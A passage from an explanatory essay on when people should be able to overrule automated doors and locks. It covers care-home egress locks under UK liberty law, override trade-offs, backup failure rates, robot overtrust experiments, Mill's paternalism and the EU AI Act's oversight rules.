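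Sixty false alarms a month mean two wasted trips a night if the alert only calls a carer, which is probably tolerable. If the alert locks a door, it shuts in somebody who was only going to the garden or the kitchen, and does so 60 times a month. Prediction is therefore much better suited to sending help than to locking doors. Software could also allow residents more freedom than a ward-wide lock does, for instance by letting someone who is steady on their feet into an enclosed garden at any hour.

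Prediction also creates a legal problem. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the British government's guidance on the ruling, lists attempts to leave as a form of objection. If a system detects that a resident is getting restless and has a carer steer her back to bed every night, she may never reach the door. Her file will show no attempts to leave, and an assessor may conclude that she is content. The Supreme Court gave a similar warning about sedatives, which can suppress objections. Homes should keep a record of every time the system or a carer turns somebody back, and show it to the assessor.

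It is unclear who could challenge the software. If the council has authorised the confinement, the resident or her representative can challenge it in the Court of Protection. If the home has decided that she isn't deprived of her liberty, she may have no such representative. Her family can complain to the home or ask the council to investigate, but they first have to find out that a program is making the decision. To argue against it, they need more than a risk score. They need to know what the system detected and which member of staff agreed with it.

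### A resident at the door at 2 am

Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and has moderate dementia, lives in an English care home. At 2 am she pushes the front door and says she has to get home to her children, who are in their fifties. The door has a controlled-egress lock that works as the IBC requires, so it stays shut.

| How soon | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The night carer | Talk to her, walk with her, open the door or keep it shut for now |
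| The next day | The home's manager | Ask the council to authorise her confinement. If it is urgent, the home can authorise it for up to seven days, and an extension can add seven more |
| Days or weeks | Independent assessors and the council | Authorise it for up to a year, or refuse |
| After that | The Court of Protection | Hear a challenge and end the confinement if it is unlawful |

The carer's decision affects Ruth most. She may be in pain, hungry or looking for the toilet, and a cup of tea or a walk round the garden may be all she wants. If she understands the risks and can weigh them, she has the right to go, even if the decision is unwise. If she can't, the carer may keep the door shut for the moment, as long as this is necessary to protect her and proportionate to the danger.

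In the morning the manager has to decide whether Ruth is deprived of her liberty. Before June 2026 she almost certainly would have been. Now it depends partly on whether she is happy there the rest of the time. Government guidance says staff should refer people who alternate between seeming content and objecting, so the manager should call the council. In an urgent case, the home that locked the door also gives the first legal authority for locking Ruth in, and up to two weeks may pass before anyone independent has decided.

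If the only carer on duty is busy upstairs, the door stays shut however long Ruth waits, because neither American code sets a deadline for staff to answer. A fire alarm or a power cut would release this lock, but might not release one on a psychiatric ward. If Ruth has smelled smoke that no detector has picked up, or another resident is hitting her, she cannot get out.

A delayed-egress door would have let Ruth into the street after 15 seconds, which is worse on most nights. It would be better if every push on the door called the carer's phone at once. If nobody answered, the call would pass to a second person within a minute, much as calls from North American lifts do. The home should also give Ruth a door she can open herself, into a fenced garden that extends far enough from the building to be safe in a fire. She still couldn't go home, but she could get away from smoke or an attacker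 without waiting for anyone.

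## When a person's choice should outrank the machine's

Ruth can't open the care home's door at 2 am, but her carer can. A shopper at a delayed exit has to wait 15 seconds, while an office worker can push a bar and leave immediately.

Four arguments support giving the person inside the final decision. That person may know something the sensors don't detect. Being trapped can cause irreversible harm. A backup release is of little use if it fails together with the lock. Locking people in needs a justification even when it makes them safer. Each argument faces a serious objection, and none holds everywhere.

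### What the person inside knows

The person inside often notices a problem before the software detects it, as in the taxi that circled a car park. They may also know things no door sensor could measure, for instance that the man beside them has just threatened them.

Software sometimes judges a danger better than people do. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane were about to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Computers on the two aircraft issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. An air traffic controller, who couldn't see those instructions, told the airliner's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. International rules now direct pilots to follow the computer when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

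The same rules let pilots disregard the computer if following it would endanger the aircraft, because pilots may have more information than the computer. The computer still takes priority over a controller on the ground, who has less.

Even very accurate software can be a poor reason to lock a door, because trapping someone who should leave and releasing someone who should stay rarely do equal harm. In an invented example, 10,000 people want to leave a building when its software recommends staying, and the recommendation is right for 99% of them. If the door stays locked, 25 of the 100 people who should leave die. If it opens, the 9,900 who should stay also walk out, and how many of them are harmed depends on what is outside.

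| What is outside | Chance that leaving needlessly is fatal | Deaths if everyone can leave | Deaths if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 25 |
| A lift shaft | 1 in 50 | 198 | 25 |

In general, the override saves lives when p × T is greater than (1 − p) × L. Here p is the share of disagreements in which the person is right, T is the chance of dying if wrongly kept in, and L is the chance of dying after leaving needlessly. With the street's figures, locking the door would save lives only if the software were wrong in fewer than about one in 2,500 disagreements.

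This counts only deaths, and real values would be hard to measure. But it suggests that better AI weakens the case for an override more slowly than one might expect, because better software lowers p, while the other two numbers depend mostly on fires and drops.

### When a mistake can't be undone

People who are free to leave can still choose to stay, and can change their minds as the smoke thickens. If the door is locked and the software turns out to be wrong, they have no such choice. This is a good reason to let people out while the evidence is still unclear.

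Leaving can cause equally irreversible harm, though. A passenger climbing out of a stalled lift can fall into the shaft, so the same argument that supports a free exit onto a street also supports a restrictor on the lift's doors. The danger of leaving a train depends on its speed, so it makes sense for the door release to work only below 5 km/h.

Mass panic seems to be less common than people think, which weakens the usual objection that frightened people will panic and leave when they ought to stay. Panic would lower p in the formula, since more of the people at the door would be wrong. But *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), a paper on how robots might guide crowds, notes that evacuees tend to form groups and follow one another calmly.

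The railway cases mostly fit this. At Clapham Common, passengers in a smoky train were frightened, but reviewers who watched the footage judged their actions logical. The people who climbed down beside a live rail at Lewisham had waited more than an hour, so they were probably fed up and badly informed rather than panicking. In Daegu many passengers died after staying in their seats as instructed, so designers should worry at least as much about people who do nothing as about a stampede.

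### Do people overrule machines in an emergency?

The best-known experiment suggests that people are too obedient. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot took a confused route. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit.

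In an evacuation experiment, all 26 volunteers followed a robot, including those who had watched it lose its way minutes earlier, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still tried to go in. The only way the researchers found to stop volunteers from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

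The volunteers may have had more ordinary reasons than blind faith for following the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have guessed they were in no danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Many were students, who may trust technology more than most people do. A student in a university building might also reasonably assume that the people in charge had put the robot there for a reason.

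In simulations without a realistic emergency, however, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Urgency may make people defer to a machine they would otherwise doubt, but this is only a plausible guess, because the studies with and without a realistic emergency also differed in other ways.

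Later work has improved the methods more than it has settled whether people trust robots too much in emergencies. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system that researchers were building because convincing emergencies are hard to stage in person. They stood by the finding of overtrust but acknowledged that many factors remained unexplored. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people as a robot guided them out of a building. They wanted to predict where evacuees would walk, so the study offers little evidence on whether people would disobey a robot that was wrong. Alan Wagner worked on both the 2016 and the 2023 experiments, so a repeat by an unconnected group would be especially useful.

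Real passengers have been much less obedient. People at Clapham Common began climbing out after about two and a half minutes, and SkyTrain passengers forced their doors open after half an hour. One likely reason is that the robot was leading the volunteers to a way out, while the passengers had none, so people who readily follow bad directions may still refuse to stay behind a locked door.

If so, an override is least useful to people who believe a mistaken instruction to stay. Any system that asks people to wait should therefore tell them in the same announcement how to get out.

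### A backup that fails with the lock

Manufacturers often respond to concerns about electronic doors by pointing to a manual backup. How much the backup helps depends heavily on whether one fault can disable both the electronic and manual mechanisms.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a door's controller fails once in 1,000 requests to open and the manual release fails once in 100 uses. If the two fail independently, both fail once in 100,000 requests.

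Now suppose that 10% of controller failures also disable the release, perhaps because both need the same battery. In 100,000 requests, the controller fails 100 times, and ten of those failures disable the release too. In the other 90, the release fails independently about 0.9 times on average. In total, 10.9 people are trapped per 100,000 requests, or about one in 9,200, roughly eleven times as many as before.

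The formula is P = c × [s + (1 − s) × r]. P is the chance that both fail, c is the controller's failure rate, r is the release's own failure rate, and s is the share of controller failures that also disable the release. Reliability engineers call that share the beta factor. Changing one number at a time shows where money is best spent:

| Change | Chance of being trapped, per request |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9,200 |
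| A release that fails once in 1,000 uses instead of once in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Shared failures cut from 10% to 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| A third of people can't find or work the release | 1 in 2,500 |

A sturdier manual handle barely helps while a tenth of the failures that disable the powered door also disable the handle. If a third of people can't find or work the handle, perhaps because it is hidden like the Tesla cable behind a speaker cover, being trapped becomes nearly four times as likely.

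The formula assumes that the controller has broken down, but software that refuses a request may be working as its designers intended. If the override goes through the same software, s can approach 100%, and the backup adds almost nothing.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a backup that wasn't separate enough from the automated system. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on faulty readings from one sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. In the second crash, the pilots used switches that stopped the software but also cut off the electric motor they could have used to bring the nose back up. At that speed, they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand.

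European Union machinery law requires, where needed for safety, that self-propelled machines have an emergency device with a "fully independent" control, so the driver can slow and stop the machine if the main device fails or loses power.

The drawback of an independent release is that software can't stop a thief, a toddler or somebody who is drunk from using it. Reinforced cockpit doors, which airlines fitted after the attacks of September 2001, show how serious misuse can be. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside could block it, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used that control to keep the captain out, then flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

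That control gave one person power over everybody else on board, whereas a release that only lets its user out gives much less. If a thief leaves through a fire exit, the shop loses some stock, and an alarm and a camera will deal with many such cases. The risk of misuse is therefore a fairly weak objection to an exit, though it is a strong one to controls that shut other people in or out.

Accidental use is easier to prevent. The machinery law requires that a control with a hazardous effect work only through a deliberate action. Requiring a second pull on a handle or putting a cover over a lever would satisfy this.

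### Keeping people in for their own good

Many people would object to a machine that locked them in, even if the software were right that staying inside was safer. The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained why in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may grab them, because nobody wants to fall into a river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn them and then let them cross, because only they can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk.

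Volvo's door gives a warning but opens on a second pull, much as Mill's passer-by may stop someone to warn him about an unsafe bridge but should then let him decide whether to cross. Hyundai's rear door doesn't allow this override when the child lock is on.

Mill made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. Designers still make roughly the same exceptions, with child locks and dementia units. But these exceptions are easy to apply too broadly. For example, a program that classed every frightened person as too agitated to decide could lock anyone in during a fire.

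Whoever locks a door to keep someone in should have to show why that person can't decide for themselves whether to leave, and show it again if circumstances change. The person shouldn't have to prove that leaving is wise. A building owner doesn't meet this burden merely by showing that the building's software is usually right.

The hardest objection to letting people overrule a machine is that they may harm others, and Mill's principle allows interference to prevent that. A drunk driver may kill a stranger, and a battery that catches fire in a lift can kill everyone inside. The passengers who climbed down onto the track at Lewisham helped to strand ten trains for hours.

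Leaving a place is usually much less dangerous to others than operating a machine. A drunk person who gets out of a car endangers few people besides themselves, but may endanger dozens by driving it. Drunkenness is therefore a good reason to restrict driving, but not to lock the car's doors. Any such restriction also needs a remedy for sober people the system wrongly refuses.

A classroom during a shooting is an awkward exception, since a pupil who opens the door may let the gunman in and endanger everyone else. American building codes still require that the door open from the inside, because a door that traps pupils can also kill a whole class and a teacher in the room can usually stop a child from opening it. When passengers climb out of a stopped train, the harm to others is mostly delay, at least if controllers stop nearby trains in time. The operator can reduce that delay by reaching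 passengers before they lose patience.

### Pausing the machine instead of stopping it

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, builds on earlier work with Schmidt to describe an option between obeying the machine and overruling it. "Intervenability" means that a user can change what an automated system is doing for a limited time or a single case, after which the system takes over again.

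Herrmann's best example is the automatic brake in a truck. When a car joins a motorway close in front, the brake may slam on needlessly, so some drivers turn the system off and then forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a preset time, then restore it and tell the driver. An emergency stop suits this poorly because restarting can be slow and costly, so people avoid using it and either put up with a process they distrust or find an unofficial way around the process.

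Herrmann sorts interventions by mental effort, meaning mainly how much planning they take:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation | Halting automatic parking while a group of children passes |
| 2 | Takes over the details for a while | Driving by hand past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes a setting for the occasion | Slowing down through beautiful scenery |
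| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold on a heating system |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period | Cutting back garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes | Delaying a home's hungriest appliances until the sun is out |

Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them. They are still a useful warning to designers. A frightened person can manage level 1 and perhaps a familiar task at level 2, so an emergency control that requires a menu of settings is too hard to use.

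Temporary overrides suit heating, speed assistance and other everyday automation. With one, Colorado's customers could have turned their cooling up for an afternoon without leaving the programme. Because the change expires, the next person to use a shared room or car finds the usual settings. The system can also record overrides, so a company can see when hundreds of drivers suspend the brake at the same junction and something needs a permanent fix. Overruling a system in small ways may also help people learn when to trust it. This might help with the problem in the robot experiment, although it was not tested there.

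The kind of intervention Herrmann describes is a poor model for an exit. The automation stays active in the background, and the system may end an intervention that might lead to danger. That is sensible for a suspended truck brake, but in a burning building it would let software that may have misjudged the fire overrule the person trying to get out. A person who has decided to leave also doesn't want the door to lock again when a timer runs out.

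### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a broad power to overrule AI, but gives it mainly to staff. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, requires that people "to whom human oversight is assigned" be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Companies must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

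Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't mention passengers or residents. Under the Act, the deployer chooses who oversees the system and must pick people with suitable competence, training and authority. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as somebody who uses an AI system under their own authority. For an AI system in a lift, that is normally the building's owner or manager. A company could give passengers their own stop button, but Article 14 doesn't require it to.

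These rules don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cooley explains that this was mainly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready. The regulation also removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope.

| Where the AI works | Does Article 14 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
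| Lifts, medical devices and some other regulated products, if the AI counts as high-risk | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and trains | Not directly. The Commission has to take its requirements into account when writing rules for them | No single date |
| Machinery | Not directly. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The entries in the first row come from a list of infrastructure uses summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the product groups come from *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The product groups don't include ordinary building doors or care-home locks, although a wireless lock might count as radio equipment.

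Two details could leave a lot of equipment outside Article 14. First, a component counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent harm or its failure would endanger people or property. A lift camera that detects e-bikes probably qualifies. Software that only saves energy would qualify only if its failure were dangerous, and an owner may well argue that a warm flat isn't dangerous. Second, a type of system already on sale before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A manufacturer that starts selling a lift camera in early 2028 could therefore keep selling the same model to private landlords for years without meeting Article 14.

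The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, gives most of the controls it requires to an operator, a driver or a supervisor. An autonomous mobile machine, such as a warehouse robot, may need a remote supervisor who can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active.

However, the European Union's rules do give other people some protection. If the operator can't see whether anyone is in danger, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people nearby must have time to get away or prevent the start. People on a lifting platform should generally be able to control its movement up and down. The rule on people trapped inside a machine protects anyone, whether or not they work there.

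The regulation doesn't cover cars or trains. It also excludes most household appliances, but not electrically operated furniture, so it probably covers an adjustable smart bed but not a portable heater. It doesn't require that a person inside an automated machine always be able to stop it or get out. The Commission could add that to the new AI requirements for machinery, which it has until August 2028 to write.
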